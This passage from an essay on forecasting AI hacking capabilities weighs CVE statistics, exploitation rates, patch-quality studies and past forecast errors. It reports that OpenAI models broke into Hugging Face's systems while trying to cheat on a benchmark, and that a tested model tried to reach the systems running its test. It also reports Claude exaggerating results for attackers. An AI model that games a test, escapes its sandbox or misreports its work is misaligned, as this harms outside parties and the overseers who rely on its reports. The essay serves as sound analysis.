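With Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, explains that a patch can block the route to a crash and leave the flaw in place. A patch can also fail the tests because it stops the program from working properly, even if the flaw is gone. In an example from PHP, a defensive patch stops the crash by rejecting unusual inputs, including some that PHP is supposed to accept. The study does not separate the two kinds of failure, so at most about a third of these patches failed because the flaw was still there.

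In Le and colleagues' figures, performance on the developers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points and crash-stopping rose by 12.5, although they write that performance on the tests improved much more slowly. The gap between the two measures narrowed from 34 points to under 30, which is still large.

They also found that small changes to the set-up could change scores a lot. Telling Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test the programs raised its crash-stopping rate on 25 C and C++ bugs from 72% to 92%, but made little difference to its results on the developers' tests. In a separate trial with web search, an agent fetched the official fix within its first four actions, much as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing with exploits. A forecasting question about AI repairs should therefore require that the maintainers accept the patch. A forecaster who has only a crash-test score should expect a noticeably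 lower rate of acceptable repairs.

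## Reading vulnerability counts and reports of real attacks

Comparisons between models usually cover a few software projects. The CVE catalogue covers most widely used software, and the number of vulnerabilities added each month roughly quadrupled between January and November 2026. But the catalogue counts vulnerabilities when they are published, which can be long after discovery and depends on many people's decisions.

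### From discovery to publication

Before a reported flaw gets a CVE entry, the software's supplier normally checks it and prepares a patch. One of several hundred authorised organisations then publishes the entry. Participants at a forum in July described growing queues, duplicate reports and suppliers too busy to check findings on time, according to notes published by the CVE Program (2026).

Findings can take a long time to become CVE entries. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that only 126 of the 23,019 findings Anthropic had announced in May had done so. When reports are backlogged, the monthly count measures how fast people process them. If suppliers can handle 1,000 reports a month and 3,000 arrive, an AI model that doubles the number arriving leaves the count at 1,000. Hiring more staff would raise the count even if nobody found anything new.

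Short-term changes in vulnerability counts mostly reflect publication schedules. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found that 43% of the entries from January to April appeared on a Tuesday or Wednesday. On the busiest day, which had 619 entries, three organisations happened to publish large batches. A monthly total can also depend heavily on one company. Microsoft's monthly patch release covered 118 CVEs in May and 571 in June, but only 208 of the June CVEs were Microsoft's own, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026).

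### The rise in 2026

Epoch AI tracks 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, that publish CVEs for widely used software. In June, it reported that their high and critical CVEs were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In a later update, Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, and compared these with the highest month before the Mythos Preview announcement, about 490. July's count was about five times that record, but this can't be compared directly with May's 262%, which is measured against the 2025 baseline. The record was about 440 in the earlier data and rose because organisations amend old entries, so forecasters should save a copy of the data they use.

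The whole catalogue grew more slowly at first. This table is calculated from the monthly totals for all organisations in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Month | All CVEs | High or critical | Change from 2025 average, high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 3,983 | 1,634 | – |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 2,561 | +57% |
| May 2026 | 6,824 | 3,247 | +99% |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 5,421 | +232% |
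| October 2026 | 17,001 | 8,492 | +420% |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 | +389% |

In April and May, the increase across all organisations was about 40% as large as the increase among the 21. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* criticises analysts for picking a group of organisations and declaring a spike. It found that only 24 of the 100 most prolific publishers had measurably sped up in the previous 18 months. Epoch AI sensibly chose its group to avoid noisy entries from less reputable sources, but its result describes major suppliers rather than software in general. By autumn, the rise across the catalogue was so large that finding one no longer depended on which organisations were counted.

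Sources also differ in what they rate as "high". In August, 57% of the catalogue's new entries had a high or critical score. Google's analysts rated only 350 of that month's disclosures, or 3%, as high-risk, because they also consider how reliably and widely attackers could use a flaw. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the analysts' high-risk count had risen by 167% since January, while their count of all disclosures had risen by 113%.

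### Models, money, reporters and record-keeping

Changes in record-keeping account for most of the growth in CVEs in early 2026. GitHub's advisory service published 785 CVEs in the first four months of 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026, partly because it gave identifiers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. VulnCheck, which also assigns identifiers, went from 26 to 837. Together they published 4,339 more CVEs than a year earlier, which is about the net growth of the whole catalogue. Gamblin estimated that AI had found less than 1% of the new entries.

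This explanation doesn't work for the summer and autumn. Gamblin projected about 5,600 CVEs for November, assuming that the pattern of early 2026 would continue, but the actual number was three times as high. Epoch AI's 21 organisations, which include GitHub only for its own products, contributed roughly three-quarters of the increase in high- and critical-severity entries between June and July.

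The effects of better models and more searching are harder to separate. At a conference in August, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described a search of the Linux kernel with earlier GPT models. His team found about 300 flaws, compared with 479 reported for Mythos. The older models found about 600 after the team added workflows like those used with Mythos, and about 1,000 after further training on the properties of known flaws. WeLiveSecurity adds that the team could not write reports as fast as it found flaws. The account doesn't give the cost or the number of flaws that the kernel's maintainers accepted, so it can't establish which model was better. It suggests that a determined team could have produced a large rise without Mythos.

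The timing also points to causes other than Mythos. *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* (Poleg, 2026) shows that the rise at twenty large suppliers had begun by February, two months before Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic had used Mythos before the announcement, but earlier models were also finding flaws by then.

Different data would isolate each cause:

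| Possible cause | Data that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Better models | Old and new models search the same code with the same tools and budget |
| More spending | Distinct confirmed flaws per dollar, month by month |
| More reporters | The number of people reporting, and confirmed flaws per person |
| Changed record-keeping | A fixed group of publishers with fixed rules, counted by date of discovery |

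Comparing organisations with and without access to a model would also help. VulnCheck reports that Apache, a group of open-source projects with access through Project Glasswing, had increased the number of CVEs it published by over 170%. Suppose similar projects without access had a 100% increase. Apache's count would have grown by a factor of 2.7 and theirs by a factor of 2.0, a ratio of 1.35, so access could explain a 35% difference rather than the full 170%. Even this comparison would not isolate the model's effect, because Anthropic also donated $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

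### How often attackers use flaws found with AI

VulnCheck's mid-year review also examined whether attackers had used the flaws that AI helped find. Garrity combined a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative with his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. He checked the 1,061 entries against VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws and found 14 matches, or 1.3%.

A share that low is normal. In an earlier report, VulnCheck (2026) found that attackers had exploited 1% of vulnerabilities in 2025. Its figure for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 was 1.4%, but this is not directly comparable with the 1.3%. VulnCheck divided the 495 flaws newly seen in attacks by the number of CVEs published in the same six months, and 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year. Without those, the share is 347 out of about 34,900, or 1.0%. Counting only the roughly 200 flaws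 that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication gives 0.6%.

The share for flaws published in that half-year is therefore probably between 0.6% and 1.0%, a little below the 1.3% for flaws found with AI. The difference may be due to chance, because with 14 cases the 95% interval around 1.3% runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. AI searches may also concentrate on important software, which attackers also prefer. The 14 cases included flaws in Windows and Linux.

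Both shares will rise, because attackers often start using a flaw long after its publication. Of the 495 newly exploited flaws, 39% had been public for no more than 31 days. Suppose the typical flaw on Garrity's list had been public for a month and will follow the same pattern. The 14 cases would then be 39% of the eventual total:

14 / 0.39 ≈ 36

That is 3.4% of the 1,061. A forecasting question should therefore specify the follow-up period, for example by asking what share of vulnerabilities attackers exploit within a year of publication.

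Counts of exploited flaws depend even more on who keeps the records. Google counted 141 from January to August, or about 18 a month (Greig 2026, *Google*). VulnCheck counted 495 in six months, or about 82 a month. VulnCheck also saw attackers exploit 61 of these flaws on vulnerable machines it runs to observe attacks, and only 12 of the 61 were on the US government's list.

A falling share can also hide a rising number of attacks. In VulnCheck's data, newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous half-year while published CVEs rose by 45%, so the share fell. Google's monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026, while zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. Someone forecasting harm should use the number of exploited flaws, and preferably the damage, rather than the share.

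VulnCheck's figure doesn't measure how often attackers use AI. An AI agent run by Hacktron AI found one of the exploited flaws, in software from BeyondTrust. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. They may have used AI to turn the published information into an attack, or done it by hand. VulnCheck's list also omits flaws that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves.

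### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. The company estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. Claude also exaggerated its findings and reported obtaining login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

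If labour were the only limit, automating that much of the work would let a group run five to ten times as many attacks. But the estimate came only from Anthropic, and it doesn't measure how much skill the remaining work required. The human operators may have made the few decisions that were essential to the attacks' success.

Critics objected that the report gave no technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Most of the evidence was in Anthropic's logs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the sources of evidence about such attacks, calls providers' logs the clearest and most detailed source, because they record exactly what a user asked the model to do. But it adds that providers share their findings only when it is in their interest. Anthropic could use the report to show that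 it detects spies, though it also had to admit that its product had helped them.

Evidence from other attacks makes the account more credible. The essay describes how the company Gambit Security gained access to an attacker's servers and recovered the instructions and project files for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Check Point Research, another security group, monitored an attacker's systems and reconstructed how the attacker had used AI to develop malware called VoidLink. These cases show that attackers use AI for substantial parts of their work. They do not confirm the 80–90% estimate or that the Chinese state was behind the 2025 campaign, so a forecaster should give those claims less weight than the general claim that attackers used Claude extensively.

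### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

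Five days later, OpenAI reported that its own models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. They used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across the two companies' systems. In August, OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters.

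This is much stronger evidence of capability than a laboratory demonstration, because the target was a working company that had not agreed to a test and that reported the attack before the models' developer did. Hugging Face also detected the intruder and responded, which is evidence of the capability's limits. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and one was not available to anyone outside OpenAI, so the incident does not show what an ordinary criminal could have done. It also does not show the success rate, since many other test runs could have ended without a break-in.

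Epoch AI argued the next day that it was unsurprising that the models could do this. Several benchmarks had already shown models finding real flaws and taking over simulated networks. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had discovered new vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices. The AI Security Institute had also described a model that tried to reach the systems running the test when it was given an impossible task. Epoch AI conceded that the exact details would have been hard to predict.

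People who write an argument after an event can pick the evidence that fits, so a forecaster should look at what they wrote beforehand. In its June review, Epoch AI concluded that the Mythos models' abilities were not just hype. It expected that making the models widely available would probably require much faster patching to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The review supports Epoch AI's claim about capability, but it gave no probability of a break-in and did not discuss models attacking outsiders during a test.

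If Hugging Face had repelled the attack, sceptics could also have cited evidence that the attack's failure was unsurprising. Mythos 5 completed only 36.7% of its runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of complete attack tasks, and the AI Security Institute's best-known cyber range had no active defenders.

Whether the models could break into a real company is a separate forecast from whether they would do so that summer. Suppose that in June one forecaster gave an 85% chance that the models could, and a sceptic gave 30%. Both thought that an accidental break-in had a 5% chance of happening by August if the models were capable of it, and that a mistaken report of one had a 0.1% chance if they were not. The likelihood ratio is 50, so a report of a break-in raises the first forecaster's probability that the models are capable to 99.6% and the sceptic's to 96%. The first forecaster learned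 little about capability, despite having given the event itself only about a 4% chance.

Other accidents followed. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reported that its models had compromised outside providers' systems several times during evaluations, though without finding or exploiting complex flaws. OpenAI described an incident at Irregular in which a configuration error gave models access to the public internet. These cases should raise a forecaster's estimate of how often tests go wrong more than their estimate of how well models develop exploits.

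### How much an absence of attacks shows

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their strongest models' cyber abilities to approved users, and open-weight models had not caught up, so most people who wanted to commit a crime could not use these models. This weakens the argument some sceptics make that if AI models were so dangerous, the world would already have seen a wave of AI attacks.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a new model would greatly help criminals if they had it. In this table, the second column is the chance of a major AI attack within six months if the model is that dangerous, and the third is the chance that investigators recognise and publicly report the use of AI. We assume there is no such attack if the model is not that dangerous. All the numbers are invented.

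| Who can use the model | Chance of an attack | Chance of a public report | Forecast after six months without a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 60% | 100% | 29% |
| Anyone | 60% | 20% | 47% |
| Approved users only | 5% | 20% | 49.7% |

In the last case, the chance of a public report is 5% × 20% = 1%. Six months without one therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.99, and the forecast hardly changes. The absence of a report would be stronger evidence after a comparable open-weight model had been available for six months.

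Google has reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. Attacks prevented this way don't appear in counts of victims.

### What threat reports may stop seeing

AI companies can detect misuse only on services they monitor. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will leave those services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards interfere with their work too often, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider. An attacker can also divide the work among several providers, so each sees only part of it.

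Suppose attackers carry out 100 AI-assisted attacks in one year, 80 of them through monitored services. The next year they carry out 200, 60 of them through those services. If providers detected and reported every attack made through their services, their reports would show a fall from 80 to 60 even though the total number of attacks had doubled.

Investigators can look for traces of AI use on the victim's machines. Some malicious programs contact a language model during an attack, and an intruder that works faster than a human could may be an AI agent. But attackers can imitate or hide these signs, and many victims never investigate closely enough to find them. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement.

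Decoy systems may remain useful for longer, because they record what an intruder does wherever the model runs. The essay recommends building decoys that attract AI agents and draw information out of them. A forecaster who sees fewer reports from AI companies should check whether decoys and investigations of actual break-ins show the same decline before concluding that attackers are using AI less.

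## Learning from past overestimates and underestimates

Some forecasts about AI and hacking are now old enough to check, and the easiest to learn from are those that gave a number.

### Forecasts that somebody scored

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop in 2025. The survey closed in January of that year, and five of its questions were about benchmark scores. Epoch AI later helped to compare the answers with the results.

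| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (CTF tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents made their largest error on Cybench, where they underestimated AI performance by 20 percentage points, even though half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

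A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the error. Some stressed how hard the test was and did not extend the trend in past scores. Many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny.

An outdated starting point probably also contributed to the error. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Irregular's figure for early 2024 was 10%. Repeating a rise from 10% to 35% during 2024 would give 60%, almost exactly the median forecast, while repeating a rise from 10% to 45% would give 80%, close to the outcome. The fit is partly luck, because different testers produced these scores, but the ten-point difference in the starting score could account for much of the error.

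The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium or higher by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 60%, and the question had resolved Yes by May. This is weak evidence of skill, because a forecast of 50% would have done only slightly worse (a likelihood ratio of 1.2). A companion question about persuasion was never resolved, because OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025 and stopped rating persuasion.

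A larger exercise suggests that the Cybench error was not unusual for AI forecasts. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The AI results it reports cover three language-model benchmarks and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and none concern hacking. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a 9.7% probability, and experts gave them 24.6%.

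The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it actually cost $7.50, so a general habit of underestimating technology can't explain their errors about AI. Neither individual forecasters nor their median forecast beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though the median was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Extending a trend is therefore a good first step, but AISI's revised doubling times show that even a recently updated trend can fall far short of actual progress.

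### The 80% ransomware claim

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The paper came from MIT Sloan and Safe Security, which sells security products.

The figure came from 2,811 attacks, of which the paper attributed 2,272, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. The paper lists eight such groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272, so it must have counted every attack by those groups, whether or not the attack involved AI. If the groups had used AI in one attack out of ten, the share of attacks involving AI would have been about 8%.

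Even the labels had weak support. Only two of the eight sources the paper cites for them mention AI in their titles. One source's description of the Akira group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" is a prediction, so it can't show what Akira did in 2023 and 2024. The other source is about FunkSec, which carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%.

In September, *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper behind the statistic after the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called it "almost complete nonsense". Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing and that somebody should find a way to measure it. The call for measurement is reasonable. Criminals' use of AI may well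 be increasing, but a single figure for two years can't show that.

Beaumont's own conclusion was also very broad. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". He based this on investigations of real incidents, in which attackers had mostly got in with stolen passwords or through unpatched equipment. Those investigations are strong evidence of how the attackers got in, but weaker evidence of whether they used AI to write their programs or emails.

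### Expectations after the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

On 4 August 2016, seven automated systems attacked one another's software and repaired their own in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million. Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks* cites Wired's headline, "Hackers Don't Have to Be Human Anymore".

Mayhem then played against people in the main contest at the DEF CON hacking conference. Mike Walker, who ran the challenge, told DARPA (2016) that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points against the winner's 113,555, according to the organisers, LegitBS (2016). But it scored less than 2% below the team in 14th place and had at times been ahead of some human teams.

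Walker's short-range forecast was therefore right, and he declined to guess when machines would beat people. His hopes for the longer term were less cautious. He spoke of "igniting an automation revolution". Nextgov's *It'll Be Brains vs. Bots in Vegas Cyberwar Sponsored by the Pentagon* (2016) quotes his argument, made before the contest, that criminals could not misuse such tools if everyone had access to them, because the flaws "will already have been patched". By 2026 anyone could download capable AI models, but maintainers still had long queues of unpatched flaws.

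The contest had been a simplified version of hacking. Its programs ran on a purpose-built operating system with seven system calls (requests a program can make of the operating system), while a team in the human contest might deal with 200. Mayhem's strength was scale. Brumley, who led the company behind it, reported in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that Mayhem had checked 37,391 ordinary Linux programs and found 13,875 new bugs, at 28 cents each. But Brumley also wrote that it looked only for the kinds of vulnerability people had programmed it to look for.

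Teams in DARPA's next contest of this type combined such methods with language models. Together, the finalists found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities in 2025, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA. People who predicted in 2016 that discovery would be automated were right about the direction, but it took nine years and required language models, which Mayhem did not use.

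### Predictions of disaster in 2026

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security executive Alex Stamos said in Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would take "something like six months" to catch up at finding bugs. After that, he said, every ransomware group would be able to find flaws and turn them into attacks.

Six months later, open-weight models were close behind the best closed ones but had not caught up, and there was no sign that every ransomware group had this ability. Stamos later told KQED that the closed models were six to twelve months ahead. The size of the gap also depends on the test. Lawfare describes an evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, was competitive on structured cyber tasks with closed models released about two months earlier, but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

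The PHP emergency came in October, just as Stamos's six months ran out, but it did not happen the way he had described. Researchers had found the critical flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, whose team found the same problem that night with a basic prompt, knowing only that something was coming in PHP. Attacks had started before the patch was out, but Mowshowitz does not establish whether the attackers had used AI.

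Two days after the patch, Häggström (2026) wrote in *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster* that the period was "probably the worst the world has ever seen" for cybersecurity. The flaw was extremely serious, and many sites had gone offline, but nobody could have added up the damage in two days. The later count of 24 compromised firewalls, though incomplete, does not support his claim.

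Fast repairs may have prevented worse. Several sites closed or went read-only until they could install the patch. The Internet Archive went offline for a short time and used Claude to write fixes for its older versions of PHP. Mowshowitz compares this to the year 2000 computer problem, which did little harm partly because people had prepared for it. A forecast of harm therefore has to include the response. If a disaster has a 30% chance when people ignore a warning and 10% when they act on it, and there is an 80% chance that they act, the forecast is

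0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

Someone who had warned of a 30% risk without action could be right even if nothing happened.

Axios reported that AI companies expected a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months, most likely a cyberattack that shut down financial services, the internet, power or water. Lawson (2026), a prominent sceptic, replied in *The Day After 2* on 14 October, just before the emergency, that cyber policy had seen "this same, failed script for thirty years". His examples include a 1996 study that imagined devastating cyberattacks by Iran. He notes that in the real war of 2026, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses.

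Lawson's history gives a useful starting estimate when combined with Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of a first event in the next year at 1/(n + 2) after n years without one. For 30 years, that is about 3%. Better AI models could make the true figure several times higher, but we can't use the rule to estimate the increase. The PHP attacks did not cut off power or banking, so they did not fulfil the companies' forecast, which runs until October 2027. But they showed that a serious AI-related emergency could occur within a week of a well-argued dismissal.

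A month earlier, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) had reported experts' view that familiar security measures could largely control the risks. That view held up fairly well in October, when the remedies were patches, filters and temporary shutdowns. By 22 November the mood had changed, and *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that AI's boosters and fiercest critics agreed that cyber disruptions "will become a way of life". Nobody can score that forecast because it has no date or threshold.

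In April, Bruce Schneier was certain that a sea change would come, but suggested that it might have just happened, have happened six months earlier or be six months away (*On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, 2026). No result could count against all three, but his May forecast was easier to check. He expected both a deluge of attackers using new flaws and much more frequent software updates (*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, 2026). Published vulnerabilities have risen much faster this year than exploited ones, so his prediction about updates has done better than his prediction about attackers.

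### Dismissals that proved too strong

A year before the Cyber Grand Challenge, Defense One's *Hackers to Military* (2015) asked people at DEF CON whether machines would beat them. One hacker answered that some classes of problem "will always be outside of the capabilities of machines". His example was logic errors, because a machine can't easily tell a mistake from something the programmer intended. He was right about the systems of his day but wrong about later ones. Eleven years later, Anthropic's December 2026 trial found such bugs in major software.

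Others at the conference gave dates. Michael Bilzor of the US Naval Academy thought that finding and exploiting flaws in any kind of system was "probably" at least a decade away, which looks reasonable now. An anonymous observer expected a machine to beat a human at capture-the-flag in seven to ten years, between 2022 and 2025. Whether that was right depends on which human the machine had to beat. Anthropic reports that Claude came 30th of 161 teams in a contest in March 2025, so it beat many people, but it solved nothing in the much harder PlaidCTF three weeks later. In August 2026, Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reported that people still held first place in another large contest, although 17 of the top 25 finishers had used AI agents.

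Most AI-written vulnerability reports could be junk while a careful user with the same models found real vulnerabilities. Heelan published his Linux kernel find in 2025, when the reports curl was receiving were still poor; they turned good in 2026. In January 2026, an update to OpenSSL, which secures web connections, fixed a dozen flaws that AISLE's AI models had found, according to *Examining the Mythos*. Someone judging by the 2025 curl reports, or by Claude's zero at PlaidCTF, could easily have concluded that language models were unable to find flaws in real software.

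Several of the first reactions to Mythos Preview were dismissive. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied to AISLE's post about small models with "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", as Telecomlive's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun* reports. AISLE's result held up, but only for recognising a flaw that someone had already isolated, and Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploit development.

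Many sceptics relied on the same test. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists Schneier, the AI critic Gary Marcus and the writer Cal Newport among those who cited it. Their agreement therefore added little evidence beyond the original experiment. Schneier did add that finding a vulnerability is different from turning it into an attack, and LeCun's dismissal was wrong on this point.

Marcus was more careful than some coverage suggested. NewsX reported that he had called the situation overhyped, but in his *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, it was a friend who wrote that the announcement "smells overhyped to me". Marcus himself bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say", but added that he had not used it and that it might still "wreak havoc". The friend also complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that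 the role of humans was unclear, which were both fair complaints in April.

Another early objection has proved sound. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that without the false alarm rate, nobody could tell whether Anthropic's examples were typical. Later reviews confirmed most of the findings but downgraded many of them. The objection was a good reason to withhold judgement, but not to conclude that the claims were false.

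Some sceptics were right for a time. In June, the security practitioner Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, called it "unsurprising" that no catastrophe had occurred. He argued that intruders can rarely achieve much without someone noticing, so a large wave of attacks would have left more traces. The scarcity of traces was good evidence about attacks up to June, but much weaker evidence about October, by which time the models had improved.

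### What the errors have in common

In most of these cases, somebody made a true observation and then applied it to a different capability, target or date.

| Claim | What was true | What it did not support |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of ransomware attacks are AI-driven | Some groups had links to AI | AI use in every attack by eight groups |
| Hackers don't have to be human (2016) | Machines could attack simplified programs | Equal skill on ordinary software |
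| Machines will never find logic errors (2015) | The systems of the time could not | The limits of later systems |
| Every ransomware group will benefit within six months | Open-weight models were improving quickly | Exploit skill and criminal use by October |
| The Mythos drama is self-delusion | Small models recognised an isolated flaw | Weak discovery and exploit skills |

Before relying on a claim, a forecaster can write down which capability, target and date the evidence covers, and then do the same for the forecast. Every difference needs its own probability. For Stamos's warning, suppose a forecaster in April gave a 40% chance that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs by October. If they did, there was a 50% chance that they could also write the exploits, and then a 50% chance that many criminals would use them. The whole chain has a probability of

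0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%

The 10% estimate covers only serious emergencies involving open-weight models. If closed models had an independent 15% chance of leading to one, the chance of at least one emergency would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 24%. A forecaster who had examined only open-weight models in April would have found good reasons for doubt and still been surprised by PHP.

These cases can't show how often people overestimate or underestimate AI, because people tend to remember bold claims that failed and forget dull ones that came true. Suppose commentators made 200 claims and 20 were wrong. If later writers retold 15 of the wrong ones and 5 of the right ones, readers would see an error rate of 75% when the true rate was 10%. The date of the review also matters, since enthusiasts of the Cyber Grand Challenge looked foolish in 2017, but now, after a year of rapid progress, the sceptics look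 worse.

To estimate an error rate, a forecaster has to fix the list of questions in advance and score every one. The 2025 survey's organisers did this, but only two of their questions were about hacking, and both covered the same year.

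## Combining the evidence into a probability

The gardener with the pumpkins had only two pieces of evidence, and they were independent. A forecaster judging an AI model may have a dozen, some of which repeat each other or bear on a different question. The forecaster can still multiply likelihood ratios, but has to sort the evidence first:

1. Word the claim so that an outsider could settle it, and put a number on any word such as "large".
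2. Choose a starting probability from a trend, or from how often similar things have happened, before weighing the new evidence.
3. List the evidence, including results that point the other way.
4. For each item, estimate how probable it would be if this exact claim were true and how probable if it were false, and divide the first number by the second.
5. Merge items that share data or a source.
6. Multiply the starting odds by the remaining ratios and convert the result to a probability.
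7. Change the starting point and the ratios within reason, and note which changes matter.
8. Record what future evidence would change the answer, and by how much.

### Two claims about Mythos Preview in June 2026

Anthropic's announcement of "a leap in these cyber skills" covered both finding and exploiting flaws, so a forecaster should split it. Suppose "large" means at least double:

- A large gain in discovery at fixed budget: on the same code and for the same money, Mythos Preview finds at least twice as many real vulnerabilities as the best earlier model.
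- A large gain in exploit development: given the same known vulnerabilities and the same money, it turns at least twice as many into working exploits.

Suppose also that, for each ability, two of the previous five leading models had brought a gain of that size. Both claims then start at a probability of 40%, or odds of 0.67. This starting point and all the ratios in the table are illustrative.

| Evidence by June 2026 | Discovery | Exploit development |
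|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's showcase vulnerabilities | 1.1 | 1 |
| Reports from Glasswing partners | 1.3 | 1 |
| Rise in published CVEs | 1.3 | 1 |
| One vulnerability found in curl | 0.6 | 1 |
| AISLE's test of small models | 0.7 | 1 |
| Epoch AI's benchmark index | 1 | 6 |
| AISI's cyber ranges | 1 | 2 |
| Anthropic's own exploit tests | 1 | 1.5 |
| All ratios multiplied | 0.78 | 18 |
| Forecast, starting from 40% | 34% | 92% |

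The odds are 0.67 × 0.78 ≈ 0.52 for discovery and 0.67 × 18 ≈ 12 for exploit development.

The showcase gets only 1.1 because Anthropic made thousands of runs and would probably have had something impressive to show even if the model were an ordinary improvement. The partner reports and the rise in CVEs get a little more, but extra spending could explain much of both. AISLE's test counts slightly against the claim because it suggests other models could have found some of the showcase flaws.

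The formula for the number of finds gives a curl ratio of 0.74 for a model twice as good as earlier tools, 0.6 for one 2.4 times as good and 0.2 for one four times as good. "At least double" covers all three cases, and using 0.6 means assuming that gains not far above double are the most likely.

For the benchmark index, the forecaster might expect a lead of about seven months 60% of the time if the gain in exploit development is large and 10% of the time if not, which gives a ratio of 6. The same lead is weak evidence about discovery because the tests in the index mostly measure exploitation. Likewise, the curl scan has a ratio of 1 for exploit development because the task was to find flaws. The ratios of 1 are approximations. For example, Epoch AI notes that two partners saw the model combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit, so the partner reports should have a ratio slightly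 above 1 in the right-hand column.

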